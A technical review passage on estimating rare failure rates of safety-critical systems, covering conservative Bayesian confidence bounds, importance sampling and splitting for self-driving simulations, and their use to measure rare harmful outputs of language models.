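The method also gives no support to any claim stronger than the goal. If p is below ε, the worst prior can put all the good cars between p and ε, so the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the cars drive. A stronger claim requires evidence for a lower ε.

### What one failure does

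With k failures in n miles, the likelihood becomes x^k (1 − x)^(n−k), which peaks at x = k/n. The worst place for the lower point can now be the floor p_l instead of ε, because a nearly perfect car would almost never fail, so a car that did fail probably isn't nearly perfect.

Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10^−15. In the worked example with θ = 0.9, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. With a floor of 10^−12 it would be about 920 million, and with a floor of zero no distance would be enough. Before the death, the floor made no difference to the required distance, so an assessor could choose it carelessly and find out only after an accident how much it affects the result.

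The gap between the conservative method and ordinary priors widens as failures accumulate. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its makers want to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. They would need 6.4 billion miles of driving with a uniform prior and 78.9 billion with the conservative method. Zhao and colleagues argue that requiring the larger figure is in the interest of public safety.

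After a developer fixes the fault, it is safer to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again, according to an earlier result that Salako and Muhammad cite. In their example, one failure raises the conservative requirement from 46,861 demands to 52,320 in total.

### Cautious choices that turn out optimistic

The worst prior depends on the question, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for everything. If the assessor wants the expected failure rate rather than the confidence that the rate is below p, the worst prior puts the bad cars at a higher rate, because a higher rate adds more to the average. Zhao and colleagues show that using this prior to calculate confidence gives an overly optimistic result.

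In the car example with θ = 0.9, after 10 million clean miles, under the prior that gives the worst expected death rate, bad cars cause about one death per 10 million miles. Such cars have only a 35% chance of a clean run that long, so the run is strong evidence against them and confidence is 96%. But bad cars with a rate just above the human one have a 90% chance of a clean run, so an assessor can guarantee only 91% confidence. A company that used the first prior to calculate confidence would pass the 95% test with less than a sixth of the miles it needs.

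A similar mistake is possible when a new system replaces an old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that the old system's distribution of failure rates is an optimistic prior for the new system once the new system has passed some tests, even if it is certainly no worse than the old one. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten. With that prior, 1,000 clean tests make it virtually certain that the new system is perfect. But if the old system was imperfect, the replacement may have reduced the failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand, making the fault harder to find. A system that fails one time in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the probability that the new system is imperfect would still be 27%.

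The records themselves can cause the same trouble. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard, but many logs record only that it failed. They tested whether a conservative method allows for the missing detail, using θ = 0.9 and the same goal of 1.09 × 10^−10, now per decision.

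Until the monitor fails, every version of the analysis requires the same number of clean decisions. If it fails once after about 9 × 10^11 clean decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure and has set a lower bound on the rate of each type needs about 10^13 more clean decisions to return to 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as the analysis without types requires. If the assessor can justify a lower bound only on the total failure rate, no number of clean decisions is enough. Under the worst-case prior consistent with that bound, a good monitor never has this type of failure, so a single one rules out every good monitor.

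They also give a remedy for cases where k failures have happened and nobody knows their types. The assessor should work out the worst case for every possible split between the types and take the lowest confidence. In their example with two failures, that means checking three splits. The same problem could arise for a chatbot whose log records only "unsafe answer" and doesn't distinguish a leaked address from instructions for a poison.

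### Carrying evidence over to the next version

Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, operating experience counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions, so developers who update a system cannot use the old version's record. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a reliable system unreliable.

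Zhao and colleagues link version A's record to version B with a second confidence figure, φ, for the belief that version B's failure rate is no higher than version A's. They assume that version A has driven its 69 million clean miles, with θ = 0.9, and ask how many more version B must drive to support the same claim.

| Confidence φ that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles for B |
|---|---|
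| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | more than 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that B is no worse than A, B needs more than a quarter of the test miles that A did. With a doubt of 20%, it needs over twice as many as A, even though the assessor can use A's record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had direct evidence that A met the engineering goal, but knows about B only that it is probably no worse than A. If the assessor has comparable evidence about B's own design, it may be better to assess B from scratch.

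At first, more miles without a failure for version A raise confidence in both A and version B, so B needs fewer test miles. But an extremely long run without a failure also makes it more likely that A is exceptionally good and B isn't, and the miles B needs can start to rise again.

The value of φ depends on what changed, and Salako and colleagues go through several cases. If B is version A with an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, then B's failures are a subset of A's, and φ can be very close to one. If engineers removed known bugs, φ depends on how often such fixes have introduced worse ones. If B comes from a generally better development process, it may still be an unusually poor product of that process. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) considers the case where the assessor also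 has some confidence that the system has no faults. That confidence lets earlier operation count for more while data on the new version are scarce.

Adding a filter that blocks some of a language model's answers resembles adding the independent monitor, at least if the failure is a harmful answer and not a needless refusal. Retraining the model doesn't, because it can change any answer. A record of steady improvement doesn't determine φ either. Zhao and colleagues make this point about the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars. The latest update may have broken the trend, and a forecast based on earlier versions won't reflect that until the next failure.

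### Where the prior confidence would come from

Everything above takes θ as given. For conventional software, assessors can base it on proofs about the code, the quality of the development process and the history of similar products. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) uses the record of earlier systems that came from the same development process and had run for long periods without failing. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to have no safety faults.

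That standard is demanding. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, it takes 29 earlier systems, all of which met the goal, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems do. If the goal is one failure in 100 million queries, each system also needs a record of about 300 million queries without a failure. A popular chatbot can handle that many in hours, but they count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Finding 29 models built in the same way is harder, because developers change their data and training methods from one model to the next.

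Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the design of a learned component the way engineers verify ordinary code. Their confidence in the car rests mainly on a simple safety subsystem, possibly with no machine learning in it, that can stop the car. Engineers can check such a subsystem by established methods. An AI agent can have a close equivalent if the failure is an action that an access control can block, such as a payment. If the failure is a piece of text, the filter that must recognise it is usually another learned model, and the developer then needs a θ for the filter.

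The literature on learned systems has not filled this gap. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, call the calculus for turning doubts into a confidence figure "very much a research topic". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, note that a language model has no specification, so what counts as a "failure" depends on who is scoring. They let the prior's parameters vary over ranges and report the highest and lowest results, which avoids committing to a single prior. This shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but the assessor still has to justify the ranges.

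That leaves expert judgement. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad recommend eliciting it through formal procedures, like those used in American nuclear risk assessments, and say that the evidence need not determine a single correct value. If several values of θ are defensible, the assessor should check whether the conclusion holds for all of them. In the car example it doesn't, because raising θ from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the required test driving from 144 million miles to none. Conservative Bayesian inference protects against hidden assumptions in the shape of the prior but not against an inflated θ.

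Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on both the original 1993 argument and the car study, wrote in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion that "strong claims remain hard to prove". He also wrote that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have before it (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

Assessors may get further by limiting how bad the system could be if their main claim is wrong. In workshop slides from June 2025, Strigini (2025) takes an analysis that supports a failure probability of 10^−7 with 90% confidence. If the failure probability could be 10^−2 in the other 10% of cases, the overall figure is

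0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2 ≈ 10^−3

The doubt accounts for nearly all of the total, so improving the 10^−7 would barely lower it. But if other facts about the system support a "backup claim" of 10^−4 even when the main analysis is wrong, the total falls to about 10^−5, a hundred times lower, with no change in θ. Strigini observes that safety analyses often already contain material for such claims, but analysts don't use it because they treat the main claim as certain. Safe operation under strict monitoring can then lower the total further, which is the reasoning behind releasing a system in stages.

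## The case for steering simulations towards failure and correcting the count

With conservative Bayesian inference, the length of a test still grows in proportion to 1/p. Rare-event simulation can avoid this growth. The tester runs the system in a simulator, makes failures common, and then corrects the count. The two main methods are importance sampling and splitting. Importance sampling draws the simulator's random inputs from a changed distribution, called the proposal distribution, and weights each draw to correct for the change. Splitting copies the runs that come closest to failure and continues the copies from there. Both methods require the tester to control the random inputs and know how likely each one is in normal use.

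### Weighting the draws

Let f(x) be the probability density of an input x in normal use, and let F be the set of inputs that make the system fail. The failure rate p is the integral of f over F. Multiplying and dividing by a second density g(x), the proposal, leaves it unchanged:

p = ∫_F f(x) dx = ∫_F [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over draws from g. Each failure counts as w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and each success counts as zero. If an input is a thousand times more common under g than under f, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is correct for any g that gives some probability to every input that can cause a failure.

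Suppose a system fails whenever a disturbance with a standard normal distribution exceeds 5. The failure rate is 2.87 × 10^−7, and naive sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead, half the draws are failures. Their weights are

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

so a draw at 5.2 counts as 1.4 millionths of a failure and a draw at 6 as 0.025 millionths. The precision depends on how much the weights vary. Here the average squared weight is 6.68 times p², which makes the relative error after n draws √(5.68/n). It reaches 10% at about 570 draws, some 600,000 times fewer than naive sampling needs.

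*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a perfect proposal, which is f(x)/p inside the failure set and zero outside it. Every draw from it is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer. But the tester would already have to know p to write this proposal down.

### Finding a proposal

The cross-entropy method approaches the perfect proposal in rounds. The tester picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and then repeats these steps:

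1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with f itself, and run the simulator on each.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure, and treat the worst few percent as failures for now.
3. Weight the inputs behind those runs by f/g, and choose the member of the family that fits them best.
4. Raise the bar in each round until it reaches real failure.

"Best" here means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. For a normal distribution of fixed width, this means centring it on the weighted average. In the example above, four rounds are enough if the tester keeps the worst 10% and uses plenty of draws. The bar rises from 1.3 to 3.0, 4.6 and 5, while the centre moves to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2.

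*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a complete self-driving system. The simulation had six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One was under test, and a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other five. The random inputs included the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and 404 of the network's weights. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The resulting proposal boxed the test car in and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

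It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. For the rarest event, the estimates for a controller that relied on lidar (laser ranging) were as follows.

| Method | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Naive, 100,000 runs | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The gain is far smaller than in the normal example, and the table leaves out the search for the proposal, which took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for naive sampling, the relative error would have been about 37%, compared with 45% for cross-entropy. A search of that size is worthwhile only when the failure is rarer or the tester can reuse the proposal.

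Long simulations make good proposals harder to find, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. An error of 5% in the same direction at each of 100 steps multiplies to a factor of more than 130. Corso and colleagues therefore let the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. If the disturbances determine everything that happens, the best proposal for a disturbance a in state s is

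g(a | s) = f(a | s) × P(failure | s, a) / P(failure | s)

The method then scales each disturbance's normal probability up or down by how much that disturbance changes the chance of failure. Nobody knows those chances in advance, so Corso and colleagues train neural networks to approximate them. They tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

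Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, in work on estimating how many particles pass through a material. The tester sets levels L₁, L₂ and so on, each closer to failure than the last, and writes the failure rate as a product:

p = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(fail | reached the last level)

A failure rate of 10^−6 can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. If 1,000 runs start each step, about 100 reach the next. The tester copies those until there are 1,000 again and continues them with fresh randomness. Each step adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error, so the total is 0.054 and the relative error is about 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, while naive sampling would need 18.5 million for the same precision.

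For a relative error of 10%, the same calculation gives these numbers.

| Failure rate | Naive runs | Splitting runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 100,000 | 8,100 |
| 10^−6 | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 10^−9 | 100 billion | 72,900 |

In the best case, where copies soon behave independently of each other, the computation that splitting requires grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/p. But a copy of a run that is half a second from a crash will probably crash in the same way.

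*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) copies a driving simulation up to the moment it crosses a threshold of closeness to a violation, then simulates the rest again with new sensor errors. In a simulated lane change, this gave better estimates from fewer simulations than naive or importance sampling.

An image does not unfold over time, so its copies cannot be varied by simulating later moments again. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead makes a long series of small random changes to each copy and rejects any change that takes the copy back below the level. In the paper's first experiment, they made 1,000 such changes to each of 10,000 inputs, which required about ten million evaluations of the network at every level. A count of runs like the one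 in the table above does not include these evaluations.

That experiment used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a network can violate a property, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in three seconds each. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs took three minutes per property and found no failures for the eight properties where they were rarest.

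Webb and colleagues then estimated how often a random change to an image's pixels, up to a set size, alters a classifier's predicted class. On a network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with naive estimates that took an hour. They also followed a digit classifier while training made it resistant to small changes. The training helped against changes twice as large as those it used. Resistance to changes three times as large began to fall after about 20 passes through the data, which a yes-or-no test of whether any harmful change exists would not have shown.

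Splitting can also do worse than naive sampling when the failure region is thin and curved, because most small changes to a copy take it out of the region and the copies barely move. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a penalty that grows smoothly with distance from failure. It uses the gradient of the simulator's safety score to move towards failure, and a neural network to reshape successive distributions so that they overlap more. Each method compared had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

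| System | Failure rate | Naive | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | about 2.5 × 10^−5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | about 9.5 × 10^−6 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the controller of the hill-climbing car for starts from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave it a tiny random starting speed, and it failed 16 times in a million. The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but A failed between two and three times as often as B. (For the racing agents, the errors cover only the spread between trials, because the reference rates were themselves uncertain.)

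### Failures that the search misses

Suppose the system in the normal example also fails when the disturbance is below −5. The failure rate doubles to 5.73 × 10^−7. A proposal centred on 5 produces a draw below −5 about once in 10^23 draws, so the tester's 570 draws give the same estimate as before, which is now half the true rate, with the same stated error of 10%. Increasing the number of draws to 57,000 reduces the stated error to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true rate. Importance sampling is still correct on average because a draw below −5 would have an enormous weight, but such draws are too rare to appear in practice.

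*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result, in which the missed region can also be the more likely one. If the second region began at −4, the true rate would be more than 110 times the estimate, and the error bars would be just as narrow.

They also show it happening in a search, using a two-dimensional test with two main ways to fail. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their stated relative error was below 5% in most settings. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low, while cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions performed well. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) likewise reports that cross-entropy estimates become less stable when there are several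 failure regions.

The highway experiment may show signs of the same problem. O'Kelly and colleagues published eight comparisons of the cross-entropy and naive estimates, four for the lidar controller and four for a camera-based one. The cross-entropy estimate was lower in seven of them, once by more than half. Chance could explain this, since the four results for each controller are not independent, but so could a proposal that missed some dangerous conditions.

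Once the tester knows about both regions, they can fix the problem by centring half the draws on 5 and half on −5, which gives a 10% error after the same 570 draws. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds every region by exhaustive search when the model is piecewise linear, as many neural networks are. The method locates the most likely failing input, cuts away the part of the space that input accounts for, and searches what remains until no failures are left. This requires the model's weights and, for large networks, a lot of computation.

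For a system whose internals the tester can't inspect, the usual precaution is to take some draws from the normal-use distribution f. If these make up a tenth of the draws, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the damage from a bad proposal. But they wouldn't reveal the second region in the example, since 57 ordinary draws have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of landing there. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) adds draws from a much wider distribution, the Cauchy, during the search. About 6% of standard Cauchy draws fall below −5, so 57 of them would almost certainly find the region. This works well in one dimension, but with hundreds of random inputs, wide draws spread so thinly that they can easily miss a small region.

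Generative models are a newer way to cover scattered failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained diffusion models, which are also used in many image generators, to produce the conditions that lead to crashes in four driving scenarios. In one scenario, the generated failures scored 0.89 on a measure of how well they matched those found by naive sampling, compared with 0.64 for the cross-entropy method.

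Comparisons like this are possible only where naive sampling still works. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results for failure rates from 10^−2 down to 10^−5, and ten million naive runs could check the lowest rate to within 10%. For a complex system with a failure rate of 10^−9, there is usually nothing to compare the estimate with, so the tester has to assume that a search that found every failure region at 10^−5 will still find them all when they are far smaller.

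### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. The bound holds even if the search missed a region where failures occur, provided that failures are monotone, meaning that whenever some conditions cause a failure, any conditions at least as extreme in every respect cause one too.

Suppose a car is following another and the test varies two disturbances: how hard the car in front brakes and how large the distance sensor's error is. If a test with hard braking and a two-metre sensor error ends safely, monotonicity implies that every test with gentler braking and a smaller error would too. Each safe test therefore clears a rectangle of conditions. The tester counts all conditions outside the cleared rectangles as failures, even conditions that were never tested. This region contains every real failure, so its probability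 is at least the failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate that probability reliably because the tester built the region and can search it exhaustively for the points on which to centre the proposal distribution.

Thousands of rectangles leave a boundary with thousands of corners, and each corner needs its own centre. Arief and colleagues smooth the boundary by training a neural network to separate safe tests from failures. They then adjust the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. In a car-following test, this cut the number of centres from 5,644 to 42.

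The guarantee is that the estimate falls below the true rate by more than a chosen fraction ε with probability at most δ, and the number of runs grows only with a power of log(1/p). It depends on these conditions:

- The failure set must be monotone.
- The tester must know the distribution of the inputs, and it must be normal or have similarly light tails. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, work out the light-tailed case.
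- The search must find every centre that the enlarged region needs, which is possible because the network that draws its boundary is piecewise linear.

The labels must also be right, since a failure recorded as a safe test would clear a whole rectangle of dangerous conditions.

Monotonicity is the hardest of these to justify. A large sensor error might trigger an emergency stop that a moderate one doesn't, making the more extreme condition safer. Arief and colleagues describe even their car-following test as only close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. In that test, the car in front changed its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Checking whether the crash rate was below 10^−8 took about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, and they estimate that naive sampling would have taken 3.7 months. They report a relative error of about 1% in estimating the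 bound, but the bound itself can be far above the crash rate if few of the safe tests came close to crashing.

### From the simulator to the road

All these methods estimate how often the system fails in the simulator, under an assumed distribution of inputs. O'Kelly and colleagues say that the rate is only as meaningful as the traffic model behind it. In the normal example, 570 draws give a sampling error of 10%. But if the real disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the true failure rate is nearly ten times the estimate. If it has the assumed standard deviation but heavier tails (a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom), the true rate is about 400 times the estimate. A record of ordinary traffic contains few of the extreme disturbances that would distinguish these cases.

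There is little direct evidence on the size of this gap for driving systems. The naive estimates that O'Kelly, Sinha and their colleagues used as a reference came from the same simulators, so the comparison tested the sampling but not the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues do cite earlier work in which traffic models of the same kind resembled real highway traffic in speeds, lane changes and hard braking. But most of those are everyday events, while the estimates concern situations that arise about once in 100,000 runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy made the simulated sensor errors more realistic by fitting their error model to real sensor data, so the errors depend on factors such as distance and whether something blocks the view. Their model can still miss a kind of error that never occurred in that data.

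Sinha and colleagues warn that the gap could make people overconfident, and they suggest looking for the worst failure rate over a range of plausible input distributions. Importance sampling lets testers do a simple version of this with little extra computation, by reweighting old runs. In the normal example, the same 570 draws also give the failure rate for a standard deviation of 1.1, with an error of about 9%. The heavier-tailed distribution needs new simulations, because reweighting the old draws would give a few far-out ones huge weights.

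A tester can also assume conditions worse than the real ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, which they describe as the first use of two failure-search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In their simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They set the noise at the limit that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring it from real sensors. The truck never crashed in 2,000 naive runs. When the noise came from a diffusion model that had learned to generate dangerous noise, the truck had nine collisions in 300 runs, and its brakes could not have prevented four of them.

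Warner and colleagues didn't reweight the 300 steered runs, so the nine failures among them don't give a failure rate. The only bound on the rate comes from the 2,000 naive runs. By the rule of three, it is 0.15% for this one manoeuvre under the assumed noise. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one, but they drew the noise independently at each moment. A real sensor could place a car a metre too far away for five seconds and stay within the specified limit, and independent noise would almost never produce such an error.

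As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, an imperfect simulator can still be useful for finding dangerous situations. It can also be useful for comparing designs. Sinha and colleagues found that one rocket design missed its landing pad about ten times as often as the other. A modest error in the wind model would probably not reverse that order, but it could easily move either design across their limit of one failure in 100,000. The gap between the test and deployment is narrower when the tester can run the deployed system itself, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do with language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, but the tester must still assume what mix of queries users will send.

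## The same methods applied to the outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it drew tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The same change raised the share from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for the safest of the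 five.

### Risk from the query and risk from the draw

The elicitation probability of a query c, written Q(c), is the chance that one randomly drawn answer to it is a failure. If P(c) is the share of real queries that are c, the failure rate is the average

p = Σ_c P(c) Q(c)

A model can have a failure rate of one in a million because every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or because one query in a million always gets a bad answer and the rest never do. Naive sampling with one answer per query can't distinguish the two cases. The methods in this section estimate Q(c) for one query at a time. With 300 random queries, they could measure the failure rate in the first case, but they would have a 99.97% chance of finding nothing wrong in the second.

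Rewording a request can also greatly change its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to bypass the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12 with the original wording and 1.5 × 10^−3 with the rewording that raised it most. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 wordings, the average probability would be at least 5.8 × 10^−5, more than ten million times the original estimate.

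### Exact probabilities, exploding weights

Importance sampling requires the probability of each draw in normal use. Researchers testing self-driving cars had to take it from a traffic model, but a language model computes it exactly. The probability of an answer y with L tokens, given the query, is

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1))

Suppose the tester draws answers from a proxy, a second model q that fails more often. Each failing answer y then has weight p(y)/q(y), the product of its per-token ratios. This product is the main difficulty with long answers.

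Suppose the proxy fails half the time but has also picked up an irrelevant habit. At every step, the original model is evenly split between two harmless tokens, while the proxy chooses one of them 60% of the time. The ratio for each step is 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4. Its average under the proxy is 1, but the average of its square is

0.6 × (0.5/0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4)² = 1.0417

and over L tokens this grows to 1.0417^L. If the habit is unrelated to the failures, a relative error of 10% takes 100 × (2 × 1.0417^L − 1) draws.

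| Length of answer | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 201 |
| 50 tokens | 1,440 |
| 100 tokens | 11,800 |
| 500 tokens | 146 billion |

If the elicitation probability is one in a million, this proxy is worse than naive sampling beyond about 320 tokens.

Yang and colleagues give the general formula. If the proxy fails with probability r, the squared relative error after n draws is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

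Here χ² measures how unevenly the proxy raises the probabilities of different failing answers. It is zero only if the proxy multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, it is 1.0417^L − 1. Making failures more common under the proxy shrinks the first term but can increase the second.

The tester may not notice the problem. In the 500-token example, the median weight is about 1/24,000 of the average, because the average depends on a few enormous weights. Most batches won't contain any of these, so their estimates will be much too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can look well behaved even when the proxy almost never writes some important kinds of failing answer.

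### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the model under test as the proxy. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Run a pilot on a tenth of the queries, and use the cross-entropy criterion to choose one proxy from a family of candidates.
2. Draw 1,000 answers to each query from that proxy.
3. Have a judge, which is another language model, label each answer as harmful or not.
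4. Add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by 1,000.

Two features of the proxy limit how large the weights can get. At each step, the proxy can mix in some of the original model's token probabilities, which caps each token's ratio. The proxy can also generate only the first few tokens, with the original model generating the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1. In the example above, switching after 10 tokens would keep the requirement at 201 draws for an answer of any length, as long as half the answers still failed. Switching early works if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses, but it's less likely to work for a failure that depends on something late in a long answer.

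The estimates generally agreed with those from naive sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues found similar agreement for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each.

The evidence is weaker for rarer failures, because the reference was a naive sample of 10,000 answers per query. An elicitation probability of 10^−3 produces about ten failures in such a sample, which gives a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At 10^−4 there is typically a single failure, and the interval is from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out queries with no failures in the reference sample. A query with a true probability of 10^−5 has about a one in ten chance of producing a failure in the sample, and if it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high. A sample of 10,000 answers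 is far too small to check estimates such as 5 × 10^−12.

### Extrapolating back to a fine-tuned model

A developer who fine-tunes a model to remove a failure has both the earlier model and the fine-tuned one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses both to define a series of models along a scale α, with the fine-tuned model at −1 and the earlier one at 0. Failures become more common as α rises. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common and extrapolates back to values where they are rare.

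The extrapolation needs a slope, which the tester can get from a single batch. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities p_α(y) of all failing answers, so

d ln P/dα = Σ (over failing y) [p_α(y)/P(α)] × d ln p_α(y)/dα

The bracket is the probability of answer y among failures. The slope is therefore the average, over failing answers, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with α. The tester can compute this from token probabilities. It is a sum over tokens, so it doesn't explode the way a product of ratios can. If s is the slope at the measuring point α*, the estimate for a model at β is

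P(β) ≈ P(α*) e^(−s(α* − β))

In the paper's running example, the model must compare two secret tokens in Python code. It fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps lower, so if the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be about 3.2 × 10^−5. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three.

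To choose α*, the tester first measures how far the answers move from the earlier model's along the scale, which requires no labels, and tries to stop just before the failure rate levels off. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, had already extrapolated along a similar scale for Qwen 3 4B, but they fitted a line to labelled batches at several points. Reichherzer and colleagues found that, with the same number of labels, a four-point fit was typically off by a factor of 2.1 and the single-batch slope by a factor of 1.35.

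The method was tested on 41 failure rates of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, all for insecure code. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers. For short expressions, importance sampling with a pilot was slightly more accurate than the new method (typically off by a factor of 1.19, against 1.36) but needed 56,100 labelled answers, against 14,300. The new method's advantage is mainly that it needs fewer labels, because its scan brought its total to 50,200 answers.

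For whole functions, the two approaches failed in different cases. The table shows five of the twelve cases. Its second column is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the failures in the amplified batch. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the direct count, so a perfect estimate is 1.

| Direct count | Failures also in the batch | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch |
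|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^−4 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10^−4 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10^−5 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10^−3 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 × 10^−4 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

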